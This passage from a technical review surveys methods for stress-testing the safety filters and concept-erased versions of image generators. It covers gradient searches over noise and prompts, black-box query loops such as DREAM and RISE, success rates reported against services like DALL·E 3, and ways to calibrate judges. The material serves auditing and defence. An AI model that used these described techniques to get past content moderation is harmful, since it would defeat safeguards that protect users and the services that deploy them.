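where s depends on the denoising network and the prompt. Time runs from T, where the latent is pure noise, down to 0, where the image is finished.

Let a(t) stand for the gradient of L with respect to the latent at time t. The auditor can calculate a(0) directly from the finished image and wants a(T), the gradient for the initial noise. The two are linked by a second equation,

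da/dt = −a(t)ᵀ ∂s/∂z

which is the chain rule in continuous form. Solving it from 0 back to T takes three operations at each step:

1. Recover the latent at that time by running the denoising path in reverse.
2. Calculate how s would respond to a small change in that latent.
3. Use the result to update a(t), and discard everything that the next step doesn't need.

The memory required no longer grows with the number of steps, although the computation still does.

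Pan and colleagues also reduced the numerical error. They solved exactly for the part of s that is a simple multiple of z and approximated only the network's contribution. With ten network evaluations per image, this improved the FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, from 9.50 to 4.36. The test shows that the forward path became more accurate, but it didn't measure the accuracy of the gradients.

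On a graphics processor with 32 GB of memory, the method needed 19.63 GB to calculate the gradient for one noise array in Stable Diffusion 1.5. DOODL, an earlier method for optimising the noise, needed 23.24 GB. The newer method saves only about 16% because DOODL also avoids storing every step. It does this by running two linked denoising processes that it can reverse exactly, and the second process uses the extra memory.

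### The test on a harmless classifier

Pan and colleagues measured a success rate only on a harmless task. They used a diffusion model trained on 128-pixel pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and replaced the filter with ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

For each attempt, they generated an image of a chosen class and continued only if ResNet50 classified it correctly. They then picked another class as a target and optimised the noise to move ResNet50's prediction towards it, changing each value in the noise by at most 0.8. Of 830 images from ten classes, 51.2% ended up misclassified, counting any wrong label and not only the target.

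The paper also gives separate rates for five classes, from 45.3% for school buses to 75.8% for basketballs. These average about 59%, so they probably overstate how well the method works. One of the five, class 895 (warplanes), isn't in the appendix's list of ten classes, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the other four are on that list and each class had the same number of images, the remaining six would average only about 45%. The safer figure to quote is 51.2%.

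It is also unclear how much of the 51.2% is due to the gradients. Every image started out correctly classified, so any large change to the noise, even a random one, could only make classification worse. The paper reports no comparison with random changes of the same size.

The paper also does not report a systematic human check that the altered images still showed the original class. If a pelican had turned into a convincing flamingo, "flamingo" would be the correct label, and the result would not be evidence of a flaw in ResNet50.

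### The test on the Stable Diffusion filter

Pan and colleagues then tried the method on the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion. They measured the distance between each image's CLIP embedding and the embeddings of the unsafe concepts that Rando and colleagues had examined, and used a slightly looser bound of 0.9. In the paper, images that the filter would block appear beside similar ones that got past it.

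The paper gives no success rate for this test. The pictures are good evidence that such failures exist, and a developer wouldn't need a rate to start investigating. But they could be typical results or the best of many attempts, so they can't be used to compare this filter with another or with a repaired version of itself.

An auditor could also leave out the generator and alter the pixels of a finished image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested the detection of sexual and other unsuitable images this way, and standard CLIP's accuracy fell below 6%. That is a serious weakness in a filter for uploaded pictures, but someone using a hosted generator can't edit an image before it reaches the filter. Searching through the generator is more realistic because it finds only images that the generator can make.

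### How large a bound of 0.8 is

Pan and colleagues describe the search as covering a small neighbourhood of the original noise, but the limit of 0.8 allows a large change. Each number in the noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so about 58% of the numbers lie within 0.8 of zero. A change at the limit could therefore reverse the sign of more than half the array.

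It could also produce noise that the system would never draw by itself. If the optimiser changed every number by the maximum allowed, in directions unrelated to the original noise, the array's length (the square root of the sum of its squares) would grow by about 28%. The length of random arrays of this size typically varies by less than 1%. The 28% figure is an extreme case, and the paper doesn't report how far the noise actually moved.

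A newer search stayed much closer to ordinary noise. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, studied SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, which can make an image in a single step. They tested versions that other researchers' methods had retrained to forget certain concepts. Their search tries to

maximise R(G(z_T, c), c) + K(z_T)

where R combines scores from several models for how well the image fits the prompt and how much people would like it. K replaces the fixed bound with a term that favours noise close to the normal distribution. The researchers combined several scores because an optimiser can exploit the blind spots of a single one and produce high-scoring pictures that are distorted or don't match the prompt.

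After 50 steps on the original SD-Turbo, the noise array had moved by 28.8 on average, compared with a typical length (Euclidean norm) of 128. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.22 per number. The density of the optimised noise under the normal distribution was close to that of a random draw, but this density depends only on the array's length, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often random noise would cause the same failure.

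On a model retrained with a method called ESD, the search still raised the average probability of explicit content from 0.09 to 0.61, according to a separate classifier. It also avoided the memory problem, because it had to work back through only one denoising step. It took 0.55 seconds on average and used about 20 GB of memory.

R rewards images that show the forbidden content, in a setting with no filter. L in AdjointDPM instead rewards images that get past the filter, whether or not they still show that content.

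### Whether a user could do the same

Users of hosted services rarely control the initial noise. Some services let users choose a seed, but this only selects one of many random arrays, and users can't edit the numbers in it.

People who have the weights can edit the noise, but they can switch off the filter much more easily. A gradient search over noise is therefore a poor imitation of most real misuse. It is more useful for diagnosis, because a developer can use it to find forbidden images that the filter scores too low.

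Ordinary users get new noise whenever they repeat a request. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether new noise can bring back a concept that a model has been retrained to forget. They took prompts that had produced no forbidden content with one fixed seed and changed only the random noise, without any optimisation. The concept came back in up to 55% of the images, depending on the retraining method. They call the apparent safety in fixed-seed tests a "safety illusion".

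These were open models without an outer filter, so the figure doesn't carry over to a commercial service. But the experiment suggests a good way to reproduce a failure through the public interface, which is to send the same prompt many times and count how often the failure occurs with the service's own random noise.

Testing only with text prompts can miss what a model is still able to draw. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) examined models retrained to forget certain concepts and found noise arrays from which they still recreated pictures of those concepts. The arrays could plausibly have been drawn at random. Prompts describing the concepts produced such pictures much less reliably than before the retraining.

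### When the gradients are wrong

An auditor can verify a failure found with poor gradients by running the changed noise through the real system and looking at the image. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there was no failure to find or the gradients pointed the wrong way.

Attacking DiffPure, a defence for image classifiers, is a related problem. DiffPure adds noise to each picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean it, which should remove any hidden manipulation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, used the adjoint method to attack the defence without running out of memory.

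Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the test with better gradients. They approximated the denoising process with one that had fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fitted in memory. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. They measured the robust accuracy of DiffPure and other defences, which is the share of pictures that the system still classified correctly under attack.

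| Defence | Robust accuracy in the weaker test | Robust accuracy with more direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (adjoint method) | 46.84% (shorter process) |
| GDMP | 75.59% (approximation that skips the defence's own gradient) | 24.06% (shorter process) |
| SODEF | 57.76% (adjoint method) | 49.28% (full backpropagation) |

The choice of gradient reversed the conclusion about SODEF. The same classifier scored 53.69% without any defence. SODEF seemed to improve on that score in the adjoint test, but full backpropagation showed that it did slightly worse.

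Even the improved tests may have been too weak. According to *ADBM* (2024), the shorter process still doesn't give the full gradient. Another team computed the full gradient with checkpointing, but used too few attack steps or too few random samples.

These experiments concern classifiers, and none used AdjointDPM. Pan and colleagues solve part of the equation exactly, which should make their gradients more accurate. But they didn't compare those gradients with ones from full backpropagation, so the size of the remaining error is unknown.

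*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, identifies two causes of error, one of which is reconstructing the path in reverse. Suppose each forward step adds a quarter of the current value. Four steps from 1 lead to 2.44, but four reverse steps that each subtract a quarter of the current value lead back to 0.77 instead of 1. The adjoint method then calculates its gradient along a path the sampler never took. *Greed is Good* (2025) describes the same problem in guided image generation and suggests storing the forward path or using a reversible solver, although reversible solvers are often unstable.

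The other cause, which remains even if the reconstruction is perfect, is that the continuous equation describes an ideal path with infinitely many steps, while a real sampler may take 30. *Differentiating through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) explains that backpropagation through the sampler's actual steps gives the exact gradient for that sampler. The adjoint equation gives the same gradient only as the steps become very small.

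AdjointDPM calculates gradients for a deterministic sampler, but some systems use samplers that add fresh noise at every step. AdjointDEIS (Blasingame and Liu, 2024) extends the adjoint method to these samplers. An auditor who searches such a system using gradients from a deterministic sampler may be optimising the wrong process.

Lee and Kim recommend full backpropagation where memory allows. Where it doesn't, they recommend a shorter process rather than the adjoint method. Checkpointing makes full backpropagation practical more often. Whichever method the auditor chooses, they can check the gradient with little computation by making a small change to the noise. In the worked example, lowering the first noise number by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 should reduce the score by 0.011. If the real system's score rises instead, the gradient is wrong.

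### Searching over text

A search over text is closer to what most users could do, but an optimiser can't change a word by 0.01. So gradient searches over text adjust the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, then convert the result back into real words.

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, used such a search on several versions of Stable Diffusion with built-in protections. They selected prompts that led the ordinary model, but not the protected one, to draw something unwanted. The search then altered each prompt to make the protected model behave like the ordinary one. They generated three images per altered prompt and counted the protection as having failed if an automatic classifier found the unwanted content in any of them.

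Two of the tests used harmless subjects, with models retrained not to draw cars or French horns. The researchers combined two variants of the search and found working alterations for 56.6% of the car prompts and 72.7% of the French horn prompts. For sexual content, the combined rate ranged from 41% to 67% across four protected models. The researchers concluded that evaluations on limited sets of prompts can create "a false sense of safety".

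The comparison with random changes supports this conclusion, though it makes the optimiser look less impressive. Inserting random words, which takes no skill, made 22.7% of the car prompts and 18.9% of the French horn prompts fail. A benchmark had counted all of these prompts as safe before the change. The percentages apply only to prompts chosen in this way, so they are a poor guide to ordinary requests.

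Chin and colleagues also found that a protection can hide failures from the search without preventing them. Some of the models steer each image away from a list of unsafe concepts. When the researchers turned this steering off during the search and back on for the final test, one variant of the search found more failures. Its success rate against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion rose from 25.7% to 41.0%. An auditor who searched only with the protection on would have overestimated how well it worked.

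Some prompts for sexual content that had defeated all four open models also worked on the commercial services of the time, whose internals the researchers couldn't see. The failure rate was 8.8% on DALL·E 3 and 30.7% on Midjourney. Access to open models can therefore help an auditor test a closed one, but results vary too much between services for one to stand in for another.

The result also depends heavily on the search method. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, applied several tests to models retrained to forget one of ten kinds of object or three art styles. For a model retrained with a version of ESD, they measured how often a classifier recognised the missing concept:

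| Test | Images showing the concept |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.6% |
| Gradient search over the words of the prompt | 21.0% |
| Extra random noise during generation | 30.7% |
| Gradient search for a new artificial word | 65.9% |

One of the gradient searches found less than the test with extra noise, which used no gradients. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. But in some cases the test also recovered a concept that the gradient searches had failed to recover from the most thoroughly retrained models.

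Search methods that work on one generation of models can fail on the next. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that searches developed for Stable Diffusion did poorly on the newer Flux models, which use a different design and a different text encoder. A method built for Flux could still recover the erased concepts, so the poor results came from the searches and not from better erasure.

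## Searching by repeated queries when the model's internals are hidden

An auditor with black-box access sends a request, looks at what comes back and uses it to choose the next request, because they can't calculate how a change to the input would affect the result. This can take thousands of images, but it tests the whole system, including parts that have no gradient, such as keyword lists. It also finds failures through the same interface that users have.

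### The query loop

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, reduced several earlier search methods to one loop:

1. Choose a starting prompt x.
2. Send x to the system and score the result, S(G(x)), where G now includes the filters.
3. If the score reaches a threshold τ, or the attempt has used up its budget of steps, save the prompt and start again with a new one.
4. Otherwise, use the score to change x and go back to step 2.

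The score usually comes from an image classifier, so a prompt whose score reaches the threshold τ is only a candidate until an independent judge confirms it. The loop also saves the last prompt of every attempt that used up its query budget without reaching τ, so an auditor who counts all the saved prompts will count these failed attempts as findings.

The methods differ most in step 4. Some replace individual words, while others use a language model to rewrite the whole prompt. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a version in which one model writes prompts and another judges the results. The second model returns scores and written reasons, including feedback on progress between attempts, and the first uses them to write a new prompt.

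### What a blocked request reveals

Suppose a service bans bicycles. One prompt produces a picture that scores just above the filter's threshold, and another produces one far above it. The service blocks both, so the optimiser gives both prompts a score of zero and has no basis for choosing the better one to vary.

Some services reveal a little more. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted the reply to a blocked GPT-Image-2 request. It gave the stage ("output") and the category ("sexual"), but no image or score. A block at the output stage means the request passed the input check but the output check rejected the picture. An auditor should record input-stage blocks separately, because they give no evidence about what the generator would have drawn.

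Blocks also become less informative as they become more common. If a service blocks half of the requests in a search, the outcome of the next one provides one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, but if it blocks 98%, the outcome provides only 0.14 bits on average.

Kharlapenko and colleagues, who developed the RISE method, tried to collect examples for training a prompt writer, using an open generator behind a moderation filter. With a permissive threshold, 1,444 calls produced 51 images that their automatic judge counted as violations. With a strict threshold, 1,550 calls produced only 3, far too few to train on. At that rate, 100 calls in a row would produce no violations about 82% of the time.

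Some developers retrain a generator to draw something harmless instead of blocking the request. Such a generator can be just as hard to search. JailFuzzer, an earlier search method, relies partly on knowing whether a filter blocked the prompt. In tests by Li and colleagues, it succeeded with 38 to 76% of its prompts against filters, but 24 to 52% against retrained generators. They suggest that the success rate dropped because retrained generators don't provide that signal.

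### Passing the filter and breaking the policy

*GenBreak*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, argues that earlier searches tended either to find prompts for very harmful images that filters easily caught, or to get past the filters with images that weren't really harmful.

An example with three prompts shows how the choice of score can cause this:

| Prompt | Chance of passing the filters | Chance that a delivered picture shows a bicycle | Chance of a moderation failure |
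|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 20% |

An optimiser will choose A if it is rewarded only for passing the filters, and B if it is rewarded only for bicycles. Adding the two rewards doesn't solve the problem, because C still comes last with 0.90, behind A with 0.92 and B with 0.95. Multiplying them gives the chance of a moderation failure, which is highest for C by a wide margin.

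*GenBreak* trains a language model to write prompts, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning against a stand-in generator. It rewards prompts for getting past filters and for how harmful the resulting image is, and also tries to keep the prompts coherent and varied.

The gap between the two conditions can be large on real services. Li and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with prompts from FLIRT, an earlier method that rewrites prompts with a language model. The service returned an image in 28.3% of attempts, but human raters confirmed success in only 2.8%. Reporting the first number as the moderation failure rate would exaggerate it about tenfold.

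### Searching one prompt at a time

The simplest search revises a single prompt until it gets past moderation or reaches the query limit. It needs little preparation and leaves a clear record of how each failure arose. It is good for checking whether slightly altered versions of a prompt known to get past moderation still do so.

Each additional prompt adds to the computation required. Kharlapenko and colleagues' reimplementation of MACPrompt typically called the generator about 30 times per prompt and could call it up to 100 times. Li and colleagues report that Prompting4Debugging, Chin and colleagues' gradient search over text, needs about 3,000 rounds and 30 minutes per prompt.

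Li and colleagues also criticise these methods for starting each attempt without using the results of earlier ones. The search may therefore repeat mistakes or keep returning to nearly the same prompt. Its findings tend to stay close to the starting prompts, so the choice of those prompts matters. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes having people write the starting prompts and then extending the set automatically, because automated methods can miss failures that depend on culture or context.

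### Learning a distribution of prompts

DREAM trains a language model to produce many different prompts that cause failures. Once training ends, the auditor can draw new prompts from the model without searching for each one.

Let p_θ(x) be the probability that the language model, with parameters θ, writes the prompt x. Li and colleagues want this to match q*(x), the unknown distribution of prompts that cause failures. They have no representative sample from q*, so they give each prompt an energy E(x), which is lower for more desirable prompts, and assume that

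q*(x) = exp(−βE(x)) / Z

where β controls how strongly the distribution favours low energies and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They measure the mismatch between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p_θ(x) − log q*(x) over prompts from the language model. Substituting the formula for q*, dividing by β and dropping the constant leaves

minimise the average of E(x) + (1/β) log p_θ(x)

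The first term favours prompts that work. The second penalises the model for concentrating its probability on a few prompts.

The energy has two parts. One compares the image with a written description of the target, such as "a picture of a bicycle", and gives a lower energy to a closer match. If a filter replaces the image with a black square, the match is poor, so this part tests both whether the prompt passes the filter and whether the image breaks the policy. The other part penalises prompts that resemble each other. Adding this penalty made the prompts more varied but cut the success rate on one generator from 90.8% to 76.4%.

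### Estimating a gradient from paired queries

DREAM's optimiser adjusts the parameters of the language model. In principle, it could compute their gradients by backpropagating from the finished image, but Li and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 2 TB of memory for 32 images. Even then, a keyword filter would have no gradient.

They used a method from 1992 called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It picks a random direction Δ, moves all the parameters a small distance ε along it, and then moves them the same distance the opposite way. If L is the average score in each position, the estimated gradient is

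g = [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ − εΔ)] / (2ε) · Δ

Suppose a higher score is better and ε is 0.1. If the score is 0.42 after the positive step and 0.36 after the negative one, the slope is (0.42 − 0.36) / 0.2 = 0.3. Because the slope is positive, the optimiser should move along Δ. DREAM uses the same calculation but moves in the opposite direction because it minimises an energy.

A single pair of queries gives the slope in only one direction. For example, a model might have two parameters and a true gradient of (0.5, 0.2). If Δ is (1, −1), the slope is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the estimate is (0.3, −0.3), which has the wrong sign for the second parameter. If Δ is (1, 1), the slope is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the estimate is (0.7, 0.7). The average of the two estimates is (0.5, 0.2), the true gradient.

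DREAM's language model has about 27 billion parameters, so the search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. But each pair requires only two evaluations, regardless of the number of parameters, and the errors partly cancel over many steps.

Random variation in the scores is a bigger difficulty. Scores vary because the language model writes different prompts each time and the generator starts from different noise. If each score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the slope would have a standard deviation of 0.35, larger than the slope itself. Averaging over 12 or 13 pairs would reduce this to 0.1.

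Li and colleagues reduced this problem by using four pairs per step at the start, when choosing the right direction matters most, and gradually lowering the number to one. They also mixed each new estimate with earlier ones. In about 13 hours of training, their version reached a success rate of 76.0%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary SPSA.

Training took about 300 steps with batches of 32 prompts. If each prompt produced one image, the two evaluations in each step used 64 images, so the whole run needed at least 19,200. That is reasonable for a developer testing its own model but could be slow and expensive through a public interface.

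### How well DREAM worked

Li and colleagues tested DREAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on five models that other researchers had retrained or edited to avoid unsafe content, and on four filters placed around the original model. They compared DREAM with eight automated methods and two collections of human-written prompts. They generated three images from each of 1,024 DREAM prompts and counted a prompt as successful if an automatic classifier found the forbidden content in any of the three images.

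The results for sexual content were:

| System | DREAM | Best of the ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| CA (retrained model) | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| ESD (retrained model) | 72.1% | 43.3% |
| UCE (edited model) | 89.0% | 59.9% |
| SafeGen (retrained model) | 81.6% | 61.9% |
| RECE (edited model) | 91.3% | 52.2% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 64.7% | 51.9% |
| Another image filter | 57.3% | 48.1% |
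| Text classifier | 62.3% | 48.3% |
| Filter for keywords and gibberish | 67.4% | 59.1% |

The paper's text gives a success rate above 79% for every model, but its results go as low as 72.1%. On violence, DREAM did better than the alternatives in every test except the one with the text classifier, where JailFuzzer scored 46.4% and DREAM scored 42.5%.

The safety checker barely reduced DREAM's success rate for violent content, from 87.0% of prompts without any filter to 86.4% with the checker. This is expected, since Rando and colleagues found that the checker has no concept for violence.

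Combining defences helped more. DREAM's success rate for sexual content was 52.8% against a text filter before the generator and an image filter after it, and 37.3% against a keyword filter, the ESD model and the safety checker together. Neither of the two alternative methods in this test exceeded 15%, so an auditor using only those methods would have greatly overestimated the combined defences.

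These success rates are for prompts from a trained search on fairly old open models, and most depend on an automatic classifier. When Li and colleagues used that classifier as the filter, at its default threshold, human raters confirmed success for only 16.7% of the prompts.

DREAM saves time when the auditor needs many prompts. After about 12 hours of training, it generated over 1,000 successful prompts in about five minutes. At the speed Li and colleagues report, Prompting4Debugging would produce 24 prompts in the same 12 hours. FLIRT was faster than DREAM for collections of up to about 500 prompts.

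The trained language model is also partly reusable. When Li and colleagues used a model trained against CA on ESD, 57.4% of its prompts succeeded without further training and 68.5% after 50 more training steps. Reusing a model could save time when a developer releases a new version of a system, but the new search would start with the same kinds of prompts as the old one and might miss failures that the old version didn't have.

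### Evolving general strategies

Kharlapenko and colleagues designed RISE to search for a reusable strategy, a set of written instructions for producing prompts. A language model writes the prompt from the strategy, the violation criterion and a short description of a scene.

In the first phase, RISE uses 2,500 calls to explore. It maintains several separate groups of strategies and repeatedly asks a language model to revise one, using the scores and the judge's comments on earlier attempts. A quick test eliminates revisions that do clearly worse than the strategy they came from. RISE occasionally exchanges strategies between groups, and all the groups draw on shared notes about what has worked.

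A strategy's rating depends on its best few prompts. Suppose one strategy produces ten prompts that all score 0.2, perhaps because every picture shows a single wheel. Another produces nine that score 0 and one that scores 0.9 for a picture of a nearly complete bicycle. The first has the higher average over all ten prompts, 0.2 against 0.09. If only the top three prompts count, the second has the higher average, 0.3 against 0.2, so the search keeps the second strategy.

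The second phase spends 1,500 calls on the five best strategies without changing them further. It has to divide these calls between strategies that already look good and ones it has hardly tested. The rule it uses, UCB1, adds a bonus to each strategy's average score, usually

√(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that strategy. After 110 trials, a strategy that averages 0.30 over 100 trials gets a bonus of 0.31, while one that averages 0.25 over 10 trials gets 0.97. The next trial goes to the less tested strategy.

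Exploitation found confirmed violations at a higher rate than exploration on all three main services in the study. Judging by the published rates, the two phases together used about 140 calls for each successful prompt on GPT-Image-2, the strictest service, and about 36 on DALL·E 3. A finding from RISE can therefore take as many calls as one from a single-prompt search, but it also gives the auditor a strategy that can be applied to other scenes.

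### Which parts of RISE matter

Kharlapenko and colleagues removed or changed parts of the search and measured the automatic judge's success rate on a strictly filtered open generator. They ran the tests in two sets, each with its own reference run:

| Change to the search | Success rate after the change | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Evolve individual prompts instead of strategies | 0.9% | 3.67% |
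| Start from a minimal instruction and remove the guidelines for revising strategies | 0.3% | 3.67% |
| Rate strategies by the average of all their prompts | 0.92% | 2.87% |
| Stop exchanging strategies between groups | 0.56% | 2.87% |
| Remove the descriptions of scenes | 0.20% | 2.87% |
| Update the shared notes more than twice as often | 2.06% | 2.87% |

Evolving individual prompts instead of strategies, with the rest of the search unchanged, cut the success rate to about a quarter and roughly halved the variety of the wording. This is good evidence that searching over strategies helps when successes are rare. One likely reason is that RISE tests each strategy on many prompts, so a strategy's score is less noisy than a single prompt's.

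The starting instruction and guidelines mattered just as much. This test suggests that RISE also relies on general advice about how to search, although Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the criteria and a few scenes as the only human input. An auditor who applies RISE to a new type of content may have to rewrite that advice, and a poor result might mean only that the advice was unsuitable.

The success counts are small. A run of 2,500 calls tests about 830 prompts, so 3.67% is about 30 successes and 0.3% is two or three. Three other runs of the full method averaged 4.75%, which suggests results can vary by about a percentage point between runs. The large drops are probably real, but the effect of updating the notes more often could be chance.

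### Testing on a stand-in model

A stand-in for a hosted service is an open generator with filters that the auditor chooses. The auditor can see the images that the filters block, which gives the search much more information. Tests are also cheaper and don't put a live service at risk. Kharlapenko and colleagues used FLUX.2-klein, an open model, with OpenAI's moderation classifier set to a very strict threshold. They chose this setup because earlier search methods failed against it much as they did against commercial services.

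Prompts that get past a stand-in system sometimes also work on a real service. Li and colleagues trained DREAM against open filters and tried 50 of its prompts on four commercial services. Human raters confirmed success rates of 32.3% on DALL·E 3, 35.7% on Midjourney, 55.7% on DeepAI and 57.9% on Ideogram. The researchers had no access to these services' internals, so the result suggests that different systems share some weaknesses.

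A later test found a much lower success rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 of DREAM's published prompts on DALL·E 3 and the newer GPT-Image-2. Under their own automatic judge, 0.8% of the prompts succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2. Their stricter criterion probably explains part of the difference on DALL·E 3, and its filters may also have changed between the two studies.

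High scores on a stand-in can be misleading. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced three earlier methods that succeeded 92 to 100% of the time on open models, and all three scored zero on DALL·E 3. They also trained a prompt writer on data from their own stand-in. After training, its success rate rose from 3.91% to 6.82% on the stand-in but fell from 6.19% to 5.35% on DALL·E 3. Apparently, what it learned was specific to the stand-in.

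A stand-in is more reliable for testing the search itself. The auditor can give it a known weakness, such as a bicycle filter that ignores drawings, and see whether the search finds that weakness within the planned number of calls. If the search misses it in most runs, a clean result on the real service means very little. A clean result is better evidence if the search usually finds the weakness, but only about weaknesses that are similarly hard to find.

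### Choosing a search method

The choice depends on the auditor's access and the question the audit has to answer. An independent judge must confirm every positive result in this table.

| Access | Audit question | Search method | Meaning of a positive result | Meaning of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Which images does the filter score too low? | Gradient search | The filter has a weakness, but users may be unable to reach it | The filter may be strong, or the gradients may be wrong |
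| Weights, without the outer filters | Can the generator still draw the forbidden content? | Gradient search for the content itself, plus repeated random noise | The generator retains the ability | This search failed to recover the ability, but further training might restore it |
| Many queries to the developer's own system | How many different prompts cause failures? | A learned distribution, such as DREAM | The system has a range of failures that the developer can study | Successes may be too rare to learn from |
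| A few thousand queries to a hosted service | Can a determined user cause a failure? | General strategies, such as RISE | A user could cause this failure on the tested version | This search found no failure within its budget |
| A few dozen queries to a hosted service | Do variations on a known failure still work? | Single-prompt search | The weakness remains | These variations failed, but others may work |
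| No permission to search the hosted service | Does the search work, and does this type of defence have weak points? | Any of these methods on a stand-in | The stand-in has a weakness that the real service might share | The search or the stand-in may be unsuitable, and the real service remains untested |

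## Judging the images and calculating a failure rate

A search ends with a set of images that an automatic scorer flagged as possible failures. A judge then decides which of them break the policy, and the auditor calculates a failure rate from those decisions. Two auditors can get very different rates from the same images if they use different judges or divide by different totals.

### Why the filter can't be the judge

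If an auditor used a service's own bicycle filter as the judge, the measured failure rate would be zero whatever the pictures showed, because the service delivers only pictures that the filter has already accepted. A judge that resembles the filter has a milder version of the same problem. If both rely on CLIP, for example, both may fail to detect a small bicycle in a busy street.

The final judge should also be separate from the score that guides the search, because an optimiser will find pictures that the scoring model gets wrong. If a classifier wrongly detects bicycles in 1% of harmless pictures, 3,000 harmless pictures will produce about 30 false alarms, and the search will then make more pictures like those 30. CLIP similarity scores are especially easy to exploit. As *JANUS* (2026) points out, a picture of a clothed person can score highly against a request for a nude one, because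 it matches much of the rest of the request.

Kharlapenko and colleagues, who developed RISE, measured how much this matters. They reran three earlier search methods with the kind of judge each had originally used, then rescored the same output with a judge they had calibrated against human labels:

| Method | Success under its own judge | Success under the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 100% | 0% |
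| FGPI-style search | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The last row switches from counting prompts to counting images, because RPG-RT tried each of its 33 prompts 30 times. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so the share of successful prompts still fell sharply, from 52% to 9% or less. When the researchers let the three methods optimise the calibrated score instead, all three did better. The Curiosity method, for example, went from 0% to 13.0% of images on a leniently filtered open model.

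Tests of language models have the same problem. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had classified as harmful. By the paper's counts, they labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) The Best-of-N attack makes many attempts at a request and keeps the response most likely to be harmful. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

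The paper's title refers to its finding that four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This test was harder than most tests of judges because it excluded every response the first judge had considered safe, including all the easy refusals. But an adversarial search also produces many hard cases.

A second automatic judge provides only limited confirmation of the first. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) rescored some of its results with a detector not used in the original scoring. One success rate fell from 100% to 84.21%, another rose from 36.84% to 38.95%, and the paper treats the similar pattern as evidence that the evaluation is sound. However, the second detector came from Falconsai, whose detector also produced the Curiosity method's 100% result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges are sometimes wrong even when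 they agree almost unanimously. Human review of even a small sample is better evidence.

### How to calibrate a judge

Calibration measures a judge's errors before the audit's results depend on them. It has five steps:

1. Write a criterion for each policy clause, run a small pilot search and look at the false alarms. Close any loopholes the search has found, then freeze the criterion.
2. Have several people label a sample of the pictures independently, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which search made each picture.
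3. Measure how well the people agree. If they often disagree, rewrite the criterion and label again.
4. Compare the judge's decisions with the human labels and choose a threshold.
5. Test that threshold on labelled pictures that played no part in choosing it. Then start the audit and leave the threshold alone.

The usual measure of agreement in step 3 is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

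κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 pictures, each finds 10 bicycles, and they agree on 90 of the pictures. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more people. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

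Step 4 needs both precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the judge flags. A single agreement rate can't replace them. If bicycles are banned and 5% of the pictures show them, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 random images and found agreement of 59.0% for the Stable Diffusion safety checker, 73.5% for Unsafe Diffusion and 89.2% for Moderation API. The low agreement is a good reason to reject the safety checker, but the 89.2% doesn't show how many violations Moderation API misses.

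Because violations are rare, auditors usually label more of the high-scoring pictures than of the low-scoring ones. This saves work but can greatly exaggerate recall. Suppose a search makes 10,000 pictures and the judge flags 500, of which 300 are violations. The 9,500 it didn't flag contain another 95 violations, so the judge's recall is 300 / 395, or 76%. If people label 100 pictures from each group, they will find about 60 violations in the first and one in the second, which suggests a recall of 98%. To correct this, the auditor has to weight each label by the number of pictures it represents.

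Leaving out difficult images also makes the judge look more accurate. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) reports a judge with 100% precision that missed 6.3% of unsafe images, but the test kept only images on which all three human labellers, who were also the paper's authors, agreed. They disagreed about one image that the judge had called unsafe, so they discarded it. The figures therefore describe the judge's performance on clear cases.

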